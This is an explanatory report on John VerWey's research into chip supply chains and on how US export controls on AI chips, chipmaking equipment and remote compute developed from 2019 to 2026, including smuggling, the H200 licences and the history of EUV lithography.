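# John VerWey on chip export controls and access to AI compute

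## Who is John VerWey, and how do export controls reach AI compute?

John VerWey is an American analyst who studies the supply chains for computer chips, especially the machines that make them. He has worked on the subject for three US trade agencies and a national laboratory. His work bears on artificial intelligence because the United States has tried since 2022 to hold back China's AI with export controls, which are government rules that forbid companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. The rules cover both AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models (Nvidia's are the best known), and chipmaking equipment, the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. Both matter for AI compute, the processing power that AI models use, because it comes mostly from large numbers of AI chips in data centres.

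### Career and writings

VerWey studied history and Asian studies at Gonzaga University and international political economy at the London School of Economics. Before entering government, he was a program manager at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and a consultant to a European Parliament committee. In government, he worked at the Commerce Department, the US International Trade Commission (an agency that studies industries and trade) and the Office of the US Trade Representative, where he was a liaison to the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. His Commerce post was in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, according to the biography that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published when he testified in June 2022.

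By then he had moved to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, as its East Asia National Security Advisor. The job supports the government's work on export controls, supply chains and nonproliferation, so he is close to the system he analyses. He is also a non-resident fellow at the National Bureau of Asian Research. A similar fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) seems to have ended during 2026. His author note in a February paper still listed it as current, but CSET now writes that he "was" a fellow. Neither institution's biography lists a newer post than the one at the laboratory.

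VerWey wrote about chips both before and after October 2022, when the United States issued its first broad controls on AI chips. His earliest relevant papers come from his time at the trade commission. *What's Causing U.S. Semiconductor Equipment Production and Exports to Grow?* (VerWey, 2019), a short briefing from January of that year, put the American share of world semiconductor equipment production at nearly half. *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* (VerWey, 2019), a longer working paper from July, described who makes the machines, who buys them and what might disrupt the trade. He has also published in the *Journal of International Commerce and Economics* and in *IEEE Computer*.

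Around 2021 VerWey was writing a newsletter called "Semi-Literate". One post, *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, is his most direct statement on the subject of this report. The post is undated, but 2021 is a fair guess because it discusses controls from October 2020 as recent. In it he argued for controls on a few advanced machines, aimed at a few Chinese firms and coordinated with allies. The podcast ChinaTalk also interviewed him about China's chip industry and export controls; LanguaTalk, a podcast directory, gives the date as 26 March 2021. His first CSET papers were about the other half of American chip policy, the subsidies for building factories at home. One from June 2022 argued for spending part of the money on advanced packaging, the final assembly of chips.

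After October 2022 he wrote about a wider range of subjects. For CSET he wrote a history of EUV lithography, the most advanced way of printing chip patterns, from the 1980s onward. *Charting China's Export Controls* (Rafaelof, Roth and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Asian Research report with VerWey as fourth author, covers the controls that China itself imposes. In *Physical AI* (2026), VerWey moved from chips to robots but kept the same method. The paper ends with a template that analysts can use to look for chokepoints in the supply chain of any new technology. Chokepoints are steps with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut off everyone downstream.

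Two of these works carry disclaimers, so neither is evidence of what VerWey's employers thought. The trade commission's working papers represent only their authors' opinions, and VerWey ended the newsletter post with a note that the views were his own and drew only on the information he cited. He also wrote the post before the government had issued any of its broad AI chip rules, so it can't be read as his judgment of them.

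### From the lithography machine to the data centre

The 2019 working paper is a good guide to how a chip comes into being. VerWey divided production into design, manufacturing, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Some companies, Intel and Samsung among them, do all three. Others specialise. Nvidia designs chips and owns no factories; it hires a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC of Taiwan, to make them. (The paper is old enough that Nvidia ranked only tenth among the world's chip suppliers, with forecast sales of $9.4 billion for 2018.)

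The factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer. For each layer, one machine deposits a thin film of material. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto it through a mask, an etching machine removes what the pattern leaves exposed, and inspection tools check the result. The process can take more than 300 steps and more than 50 types of equipment.

Lithography determines how fine the pattern can be. The newest method, EUV lithography, uses extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. The older method, DUV lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light. A factory can make finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this raises the cost per chip.

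Few companies supply the other machines either. According to VerWey's figures for the late 2010s, three American firms held large shares of the world market: Applied Materials had slightly more than half of the market in one kind of deposition equipment, Lam Research about 60 percent in etching, and KLA-Tencor about 55 percent in process control. ASML had roughly three quarters of lithography as a whole. Export controls on equipment are conceivable only because so few companies hold so much of the market. The controls could also cost sellers revenue, because the three largest American equipment makers earned more than 90 percent of their equipment revenue abroad, and China's imports of such machines had grown from $11.1 billion in 2014 to $30.6 billion in 2018.

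A finished AI chip needs fast memory beside it. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains that even a fast processor does no work while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory layers on top of one another, delivers about 3.35 terabytes a second, compared with 25 gigabytes for traditional memory. Three companies, two of them South Korean, made all high-bandwidth memory in 2023. Server makers then build the processors and memory into machines, and a data centre links thousands of these machines into one system. Customers can use the chips over a network from another country, which is what "remote access" means in this debate.

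As early as 2019, VerWey wrote that progress in cloud computing and AI depends on progress in chips, which in turn depends on machines that can make them reliably and at a tolerable price.

### Two places to act

A government can try to limit a rival's AI compute by blocking the sale of finished chips or of the equipment used to make them.

A chip control works through a technical threshold. In October 2022 BIS required a licence for chips that exceeded both a level of processing performance and a speed of connection to other chips. Such a control quickly affects new purchases, but chipmakers can design new chips that fall below the threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language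 model. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed criterion and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. Chip controls also don't stop buyers from using the chips they already have.

Equipment controls aim to limit a buyer's ability to make its own chips. They apply based on the type of machine or the kind of factory that will receive it. They work more slowly than chip controls because a factory can often keep producing for years with the machines it already has. Each control also depends on the other. If China could buy every machine it wanted, a ban on Nvidia's chips would eventually mainly shift Nvidia's customers to Chinese chipmakers. Restricting machines would do little to limit AI compute if China could freely buy chips. The 2022 rules therefore covered both, along with components that Chinese firms might use to build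 their own chipmaking machines.

VerWey explained in his newsletter, drawing on an earlier CSET report, that either kind of control can take two legal forms. Some rules list technologies, and anyone who exports a listed item to a given country needs a licence. Others name customers or uses. The best known of these is BIS's Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions to which American firms need permission to sell specified goods. Companies that are not on the list can still buy goods that listed companies cannot. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which sold its phone business Honor in 2020. BIS did not list Honor, so Honor could deal with American suppliers again.

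How much trade an export control stops depends on how officials handle licences. VerWey noted that American companies filed only seven applications to export chipmaking equipment to China in 2018, and the government approved them all. Most machines needed no licence. For the most sensitive goods, officials usually apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse a licence unless the exporter can persuade them otherwise. In a case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Moving from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review can reopen a trade without any change to the list of controlled goods.

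Much of the chip supply chain lies outside the United States, and American law does not ordinarily govern a sale from Taiwan or the Netherlands to China. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Many advanced chips are made this way because of the American shares in deposition, etching and inspection. In 2020 BIS used the rule against any firm that made chips for Huawei with American tools, and in October 2022 it widened the rule to cover advanced computing and supercomputers.

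Until December 2024, the controls left a gap for equipment made in foreign plants. According to CSIS, a machine that an American company could not ship to an advanced Chinese factory from the United States could legally go there from a plant overseas, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. VerWey had warned in the newsletter that strict controls might push American equipment makers to move production abroad. BIS closed the gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to equipment, with exemptions for countries whose own policies matched the American ones.

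Export controls are harder to apply to remote access. Since October 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to bring advanced chips into its own data centre, even outside China. If it rented the same chips in someone else's data centre, the owner kept the chips, so the export rules largely did not apply.

### The rules from 2019 to 2026

The Dutch government acted first on the most advanced machines, under pressure from Washington. In The Wire China's *The Chip Choke Point* (2021), the analyst Noah Barkin recalled that European worries had centred on Chinese takeovers of companies, and that the breadth of the Trump administration's export controls surprised the Dutch.

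From 2022 to 2024 the United States tightened its rules on chips and chipmaking equipment together. In 2025 the two sets of rules began to diverge. BIS allowed some AI chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the proceeds, but in September it withdrew the standing permission that had let the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories. The American entries below, up to August 2025, are based on the Congressional Research Service.

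- 2019: The Dutch government withholds the licence ASML needs to ship an EUV machine to China.
- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment to make advanced chips.
- October 2023: BIS adds the A800 and H800 and extends licence requirements to companies with Chinese parents wherever they operate.
- December 2024: BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to equipment, restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 entities to the Entity List.
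- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with free access for 18 partner countries, limits on computing power for most others and a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea.
- May 2025: BIS announces the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.
- August 2025: BIS licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, with 15 percent of the proceeds going to the US government.
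- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200, and AMD the MI325X, for a 25 percent fee, as the law firm Pillsbury reports.
- January 2026: BIS puts that decision into a rule, which, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, replaces the presumption of denial for some advanced chips with case-by-case review if exporters meet security, testing and production conditions.
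- November 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends licensing to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

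## Does he think control over chips gives control over AI compute?

VerWey has written about a closely related issue but hasn't answered this question. His main article on AI hardware, *The Other Artificial Intelligence Hardware Problem* (2022), makes the narrower claim that AI developers depend on very few chipmakers, and above all on one. It treats this dependence as a danger to the United States. The article came out months before the first broad chip controls, and the version in his newsletter doesn't mention export controls.

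### One manufacturer in Taiwan

VerWey observed that most people who wrote about AI's hardware problem meant an engineering problem, and he wanted to add one of market structure. The newsletter version, Semi-Literate's *The Other AI Hardware Problem*, starts from four things AI needs: algorithms, data, talent and hardware. Chip factories cost so much that the leading AI companies had concentrated their research on the other three. None of these companies manufactured chips. They designed their own or bought someone else's, and in both cases a contract manufacturer made the chips. Older or general-purpose chips were a poor substitute because comparable results could cost tens to thousands of times more.

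VerWey then pointed out that TSMC made Google's TPU, Nvidia's A100 and the Wafer Scale Engine of the start-up Cerebras, though the three were competing products. Even Intel, once the leading American chipmaker, came to rely on TSMC. It bought the AI chip designer Habana Labs for $2 billion in 2019, then fell years behind schedule on its own manufacturing processes, and Habana turned to TSMC to keep its chips competitive.

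VerWey concluded that this creates a short-term strategic risk and a long-term innovation risk. The strategic risk is that an accident, an attack or a political crisis around Taiwan could cut American AI companies off from chips they designed themselves.

The innovation risk is that new companies will struggle to get their chips made. A start-up designing a better AI chip could expect to spend more than $20 million before it had a first working one. TSMC sells its capacity to customers who can pay, so the start-up competes for it with Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and VerWey presumed that some of the most inventive designs were losing out. He called TSMC a "kingmaker". His evidence was a list of 23 start-ups compiled by analysts at Credit Suisse. Of the 16 whose manufacturer was known, 11 used TSMC. Those 11 had raised $4.065 billion, an average of about $370 million each. The three that used GlobalFoundries,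 an American rival, had raised $500 million, an average of about $167 million each.

That is a tiny sample, and the causation may run the other way, since a start-up that has already raised a lot of money can afford TSMC. But VerWey also pointed out that only four of the 11 used TSMC's most advanced process of the time. The rest bought older processes that several of TSMC's competitors also sold, which suggested to him that they wanted TSMC's reputation as well as its technology.

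VerWey said few people had noticed the slow progress in hardware because better algorithms had made up for it. He cited a finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute needed to train a neural network to the level of AlexNet, a well-known image recognition system, had fallen 44-fold. Over the same period, the usual pace of improvement in chips would have cut the cost only 11-fold.

Developers were also using far more chips. On one standard image recognition task, training time fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, while the number of processors rose from 640 to 4,096. Training became about eight times faster with 6.4 times as many processors, so most of the gain came from adding hardware.

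These arguments have conflicting implications for export controls, though VerWey did not draw them himself. If nearly all the best AI chips come from one company, a government that can influence who the company sells to can restrict a rival's supply. But if algorithms can partly replace chips, the rival can make up for some of the loss.

This view dates from 2022, and the dependence on TSMC has lasted. TSMC is still the world's largest contract chipmaker and makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official and a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, named TSMC and Samsung as examples of allied leading-edge factories in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026).

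### Three suppliers and half of demand

In June 2022 VerWey proposed a way to judge whether a country depends too much on too few suppliers. In his statement, published in the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on U.S.-China Competition in Global Supply Chains* (2022), he used trade data to measure dependence. He matched import statistics to the 27 industries that the Treasury Department had linked to critical technologies, then calculated China's share of U.S. imports in each. China's share across all 27 fell from 40 percent in 2017 to 36 percent in 2021. Its share of semiconductors and related devices fell from 11 to 5 percent, but its share of computers was still 61 percent.

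The method takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but VerWey showed that broad categories can hide a dependence. China supplied 40 percent of imported storage batteries in 2021, but 56 percent of the lithium-ion ones. The semiconductor figure has a different weakness, because it measures only imports from China and would look just as reassuring if every other imported chip came from a single factory in Taiwan.

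His test deals with that better. He said each segment of a critical supply chain should have at least three manufacturers, at home or in allied countries, that together can meet 50 percent of current and forecast domestic demand. Where that isn't possible, the government should decide whether to accept the risk or address it. A footnote calls these numbers "notional statistics" and credits an Energy Department report on the electric grid.

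Leading-edge AI chips probably fail the test on the number of manufacturers. TSMC and Samsung both make them, and Intel is the obvious candidate for a third manufacturer, but VerWey's article presented Intel as unable to meet the needs of a firm it had bought.

They pass easily on volume, if Taiwan counts as an ally. Feith cited estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300. "American" here presumably means that American companies sell the chips, since TSMC makes many of them in Taiwan. Huawei's share of the combined total is between 0.9 and 2.3 percent, and American buyers hardly need Huawei's chips.

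It is less clear whether Taiwan should count. VerWey wrote "allied countries" in one place and "friendly countries" in another. The United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan, and a crisis there is the strategic risk he had described three months earlier. Without Taiwan, the answer depends on how many AI chips Samsung and the factories in the United States could make, which the estimates of total production don't show.

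The test also has a gap in that it adds the three manufacturers together, so one giant and two very small firms would pass. In his testimony, VerWey suggested a measure that would detect this imbalance, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each firm's market share and adds the results. Three equal firms score about 3,333. If one firm has 90 percent of the market and two have 5 percent each, the score is 8,150, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly.

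VerWey designed the test to make American supply chains more resilient. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *VerWey Briefs U.S. Congressional Commission on Supply Chain Security and Resilience* (2022) gives his panel's title as "U.S. Policies to Bolster Supply Chain Resilience". He did not argue that failing the test indicates leverage over China, though a reader might infer that China must be easy to cut off if even the United States and its allies have fewer than three suppliers.

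His test is also unreliable. The United States would probably fail it on batteries too, but there China has the leverage, since by his figures it made 80 percent of the world's battery cells. And if Samsung and Intel caught up with TSMC tomorrow, the United States would pass the test, but China would be no better off if all three companies obeyed the same export controls. Leverage over China depends on how many suppliers lie outside those controls, which his test doesn't measure.

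### Smuggled and rented chips

Even complete control over the factories wouldn't guarantee control over where the chips go, because some buyers smuggle them. Feith cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a large American server maker, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

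Some Chinese companies may not have needed smugglers. Feith argued that the government accidentally opened a loophole in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it. That rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. He said that for about a year, subsidiaries in places like Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a newer generation than the H200. On 31 May 2026, BIS stated that such sales need a licence.

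Renting compute was legal all along. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and confirmed this in 2014. VerWey told the commission that his trade figures left out software and other "intangible trade", so they also omit rented compute.

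The Biden administration issued a restriction on remote access in its final days, but the Trump administration undid it and had not replaced it by June 2026, according to Feith. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It still regulates the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. BIS will review applications case by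 case.

The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which comes to about 15,800 units. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H200s, which is a small number for a company that trains large models.

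An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because data centres that share their resources over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad, if a data centre later starts to serve Chinese customers on this scale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers less of a threat to national security.

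Another part of the rule targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that someone will re-export them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Chipmakers and packaging firms must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data centre chip unless they can show otherwise. With this rule, BIS has also reduced the ways they can show it when the chip's designer comes from certain countries. In June, Feith had warned of a possible loophole that let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung. This part of the rule is closest to VerWey's article because it uses contract manufacturers as the point of control.

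It is too early to say how well these controls work. Their success depends largely on what data centres and exporters know about their customers. Smugglers who lie about a chip's destination won't apply for a licence.

### The H200 in China

Permission to sell a chip doesn't necessarily put compute in China either, as events around the H200 show. When BIS relaxed its licensing in January 2026, the government also introduced a tariff to collect its 25 percent fee, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for laboratory tests, incur the tariff on entry, and only then go to China.

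The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could acquire the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s from Nvidia and AMD under the new rule. If the government approved every type of chip that had become eligible, the total could reach 2.3 million.

Actual deliveries were far lower. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Feith reported that no chips had reached China by April. Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without clearance to enter the mainland, according to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, and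 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

VerWey does not seem to have commented publicly on smuggling, remote access, the H200 decisions or the November rule.

### Is denying compute worth it?

Feith argued for denial in June 2026. His reasons were that compute is likely to decide the AI competition, because the best models increasingly benefit from scale, and that China is weakest in compute. He said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek had said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips was holding them back.

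The shortage is good evidence that the controls have hurt China to some extent. It is weaker evidence that they will keep Chinese models behind, because companies short of chips have a strong reason to look for the algorithmic savings VerWey described in 2022. Feith's smuggling figure is also a problem for his case. If a third of China's compute arrived illegally, many chips are getting past the controls, though he takes that as a reason to enforce them better.

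Steinfeld (2025) makes the case against in a paper for a New York University law journal. Steinfeld accepts the government's aims but concludes that in many ways export controls don't, or may not, achieve them. The controls hinder American companies in research and chip design, where the United States is strongest. They also give the Chinese government and Chinese firms more reason to invest in their own technology, possibly in directions that the United States can't control.

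The two disagree most about what China would do without the controls. Feith thinks it would pursue self-reliance anyway, and that selling it chips would only help it do so. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles although the United States never restricted those industries in a comparable way. After Washington relaxed the rules, Beijing still refused to let most of the H200s in and kept pushing for Chinese chips, which could fit either view. China may have wanted self-reliance all along, as Feith argues, or more than three years of controls may have made it unwilling to depend on American chips again, as Steinfeld warned.

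## Can equipment controls work, and do they need the Netherlands and Japan?

Equipment controls hold a chipmaker back only if no company outside the controls sells a comparable machine. VerWey estimates that American companies had about half of the world market in 2019, and their main rivals were Japanese and Dutch. For most machines, the United States therefore needs help from Japan, the Netherlands, or both.

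That is an inference from his figures. VerWey has said little about allies, beyond the call in his newsletter to coordinate equipment controls with them. He does not seem to have taken a public position on the controls that the Netherlands and Japan adopted in 2023, or on the bill in Congress that would force both countries to go further. He does offer the data in his 2019 working paper, as well as a history of EUV lithography from 2024.

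### What it costs to act alone

China was already a large customer for American chipmaking equipment in 2019. US sales to China had risen from $1.9 billion in 2014 to $4.4 billion in 2018, about a fifth of all US exports of such equipment. According to the working paper, China had at least 30 new factories or production lines on the way that would need equipment.

But China had other suppliers. Machines shipped from the United States made up only about a seventh of its equipment imports in 2018, though this leaves out what American companies shipped from plants elsewhere. Japan had 30 percent of world equipment exports from 2014 to 2018, against 23 percent for the United States and 13 percent for the Netherlands. Japan's largest equipment maker, Tokyo Electron, was slightly bigger than Lam Research and competed with American companies in deposition and etching.

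BIS was considering new controls at the time and had asked companies for comments. VerWey mostly reported their objections without endorsing them. The main objection was trade diversion, meaning that Chinese customers would buy from someone else if the controls covered only American machines. Lam told BIS that foreign rivals already sold equivalents of all its technologies.

Lam had an obvious interest in saying so. But VerWey also cited 2002 and 2008 reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as raising doubts about the controls. BIS itself had already dropped one control for this reason, an example VerWey took from a comment by Applied Materials. Until 2016 it restricted a kind of plasma etching machine that cuts straight down into the wafer. It stopped after concluding that similar machines were so widely available abroad, particularly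 in China, that the control no longer worked.

The companies also warned that lost sales would eventually lead to weaker products, because the three largest American equipment makers spent 10 to 15 percent of their sales on research. Several companies pointed to commercial satellites as an example. A 2011 report by the Defense and State Departments had found that export controls caused American satellite makers to lose a considerable share of the world market, while foreign firms built products for the customers the Americans couldn't serve.

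Another example in the paper came from CSET. After the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China turned to a domestic supplier, and within a year and a half the machine was the fastest in the world. But this was a single prestige project involving chips, so it is weak evidence of whether China could replace thousands of chipmaking machines.

### When a rival can replace the machine

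The foreign availability objection is that a buyer can get the same thing from a non-US supplier. An example with invented numbers makes it easier to judge. Suppose a Chinese factory orders ten American etching machines at $5 million each, and BIS refuses the licence.

If Tokyo Electron can deliver ten machines that are just as good, the factory may open a few months late but will then make as many chips as it would have anyway. The American company loses $50 million in sales to its Japanese rival, including the $5 million to $7.5 million it would have spent on research.

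Now suppose Tokyo Electron can deliver only four. Every wafer has to go through etching, so the whole factory runs at 40 percent of its planned output, however many other machines it has. If nobody can supply a replacement, the factory can't make that chip at all.

So a control doesn't have to cover every machine in a factory. It can cover only the machines for one indispensable step, provided that it applies to everyone who supplies them. Market shares are only a rough guide to which steps would work, because they show what customers buy today and not what they could switch to. VerWey's table of the leading equipment makers in 2018 includes no Chinese company, yet two years earlier BIS had decided that Chinese etching machines were good enough to make its own control on such machines pointless.

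Japanese companies are the most likely to replace American suppliers of deposition and etching machines, so Japan's cooperation mainly protects controls that the United States already has. Dutch cooperation matters because the Netherlands makes a machine that has no substitute.

### How a Dutch company came to own EUV lithography

In *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, VerWey (2024) asked how a technology that American government laboratories pioneered and Intel largely paid for became a Dutch monopoly. He also asked what officials could learn from this history about spotting, promoting and protecting the next important technology.

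An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with nearly flawless mirrors. The technology took about 30 years to reach a factory.

American researchers began experimenting with the underlying idea in 1981, for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, thought of using it to print chips and presented his first results in 1986 to an audience that seemed not to believe him. The same year, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories proposed something similar to the US government, whose reviewers replied that chipmakers would never need to print features that small. Lawrence Livermore, an Energy Department laboratory, proposed a first system in 1988, and in 1992 Intel approved $200 million for its own research.

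In 1993 the researchers settled on the name "extreme ultraviolet", partly to distance themselves from X-ray lithography, which didn't work. A national American programme followed in 1994, but the Energy Department soon stopped funding it as part of wider budget cuts. Intel stepped in, and from 1997 it led a consortium called EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to the national laboratories. Japan and Europe set up their own consortia. The outlook was still poor, and in 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the candidates to succeed DUV.

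The Japanese companies Canon and Nikon led the lithography market in the mid-1990s, and the US government kept them out of EUV LLC. It let ASML join in 1999 at Intel's urging. In return, ASML promised to build a US factory and buy 55 percent of the components for its EUV machines from American suppliers. Two years later, ASML bought SVG Lithography, the last American maker of lithography machines, and became the largest such maker in the world.

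EUV was repeatedly delayed. In 2005 a conference speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." ASML shipped prototypes in 2006 and a first preproduction machine in 2010. Canon had given up by 2009, and Nikon followed in 2011. ASML was by then short of cash, so in 2012 its biggest customers bought shares in it and paid for further research. Intel put in $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC put in $1 billion each. The first products with EUV chips reached customers in 2019. ASML and Nikon had quoted $15 million to $20 million for a machine in 2001, but by 2023 one reportedly cost $350 million.

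### Could anyone have seen it coming?

VerWey thought officials might have spotted EUV from publications and investments. He took his publication data from a technical history of the field, which cites 1,035 works by more than 2,800 people. Most appeared after 1997. The number of papers peaked around 1993 and 2006, and fell steeply each time when progress stalled. The real total is much higher, since the database Web of Science lists an average of 248 papers a year between 1997 and 2017.

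Kinoshita lists about 300 important contributors to the early research, up to 1996. About 225 of them worked in the United States, 45 in Japan and only 30 in Europe. Europe ended up making the machine, so the number of researchers in each region was a poor predictor of where it would be made.

VerWey turned these patterns into a checklist of signs that a field is emerging. One sign is that more than 100 contributors at 25 or more institutions produce at least 50 papers a year for five years. Another is that investors have put in more than $100 million. EUV had only about 15 papers a year between 1989 and 1993 and first passed 50 in 1998, so Intel's $200 million would have been the earlier warning. The papers also contained little about the light source, the hardest part of the machine. VerWey suspected companies kept that work secret.

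A bigger weakness is that the checklist is based on a single technology that succeeded. VerWey didn't test whether it would also have passed X-ray or electron-beam lithography, which cost companies a lot of money and failed. An official using the checklist in the 1990s might have protected the wrong technology.

### What protection would have done

VerWey's main lesson is that governments can help a technology most when it is young, but can hardly protect it then because nobody knows yet whether it matters. By the time its importance is clear, companies have taken it over. He argued that restricting EUV early would have slowed its development and hurt Intel, which wanted whichever supplier could deliver first. This is plausible, though it can't be tested.

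Limits on collaboration have drawbacks. A former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese had prevented strong competition among suppliers. The result suits American policy today, since one supplier is easier to control than three, but VerWey found no plan to bring this about. Officials kept the Japanese out and demanded American components from ASML because they feared a political row over giving taxpayer-funded technology to foreigners. The demand for components also guaranteed that the machines would contain enough American content to fall under US export controls, so the United States gained much of its present leverage over EUV by accident.

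Acquisitions mattered at least as much as research, because in an industry with so few companies, one sale can remove a country from a whole step of the supply chain. The US government reviewed ASML's purchase of SVG for security risks and approved it, but made ASML sell one of SVG's businesses. The defence company Northrop Grumman bought TRW, which had been developing EUV light sources, then closed down that work and gave the patents to a university in Florida.

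The last lesson is that companies look for profit and reliability, whatever their governments want. ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an EUV machine itself. The mirrors come from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany, and other parts of the light source come from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought. Japanese companies supply the blank masks and much of the light-sensitive coating. VerWey called the machine "Dutch in name only". He didn't say so, but this implies that governments other than the Dutch one could also hold up an EUV machine.

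None of this counts against controlling mature technology. The current dispute is about immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the pattern by putting water between the lens and the wafer. Chipmakers have used them for about two decades, so it isn't too early to protect them. VerWey's warnings about lost revenue and companies' incentives still apply.

### The controls of 2023 and ASML's sales

The Netherlands had kept EUV machines from China since 2019. In 2023 it also restricted some DUV machines, and Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. For the machines they covered, these rules cut off much of the foreign supply that American companies had complained about.

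The controls didn't end ASML's sales to China, which still accounted for 33 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. Chinese factories kept buying the machines that the Dutch rules allowed, and some may have bought early because they expected tighter rules.

There may also be a technical reason. VerWey cited an ASML estimate that a 7-nanometre chip takes 34 lithography steps with DUV and nine with EUV. He had noted in 2019 that DUV also requires more deposition, etching and measuring equipment. He was describing the whole industry, but the same logic suggests that denying China EUV while selling it everything else would increase its orders for older machines, many of them American and Japanese.

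China's share of ASML's sales of new systems then fell from 36 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). The drop is hard to attribute to the controls, because a few large orders can move a quarterly figure and China's share also falls whenever other customers buy more.

### Forcing the allies to match

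In April 2026, members of both American parties introduced the MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware. In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the act would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American rules to their equipment. The sponsors later dropped some restrictions under pressure from allies and American companies, but a version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* still restricted ASML's immersion DUV machines throughout China.

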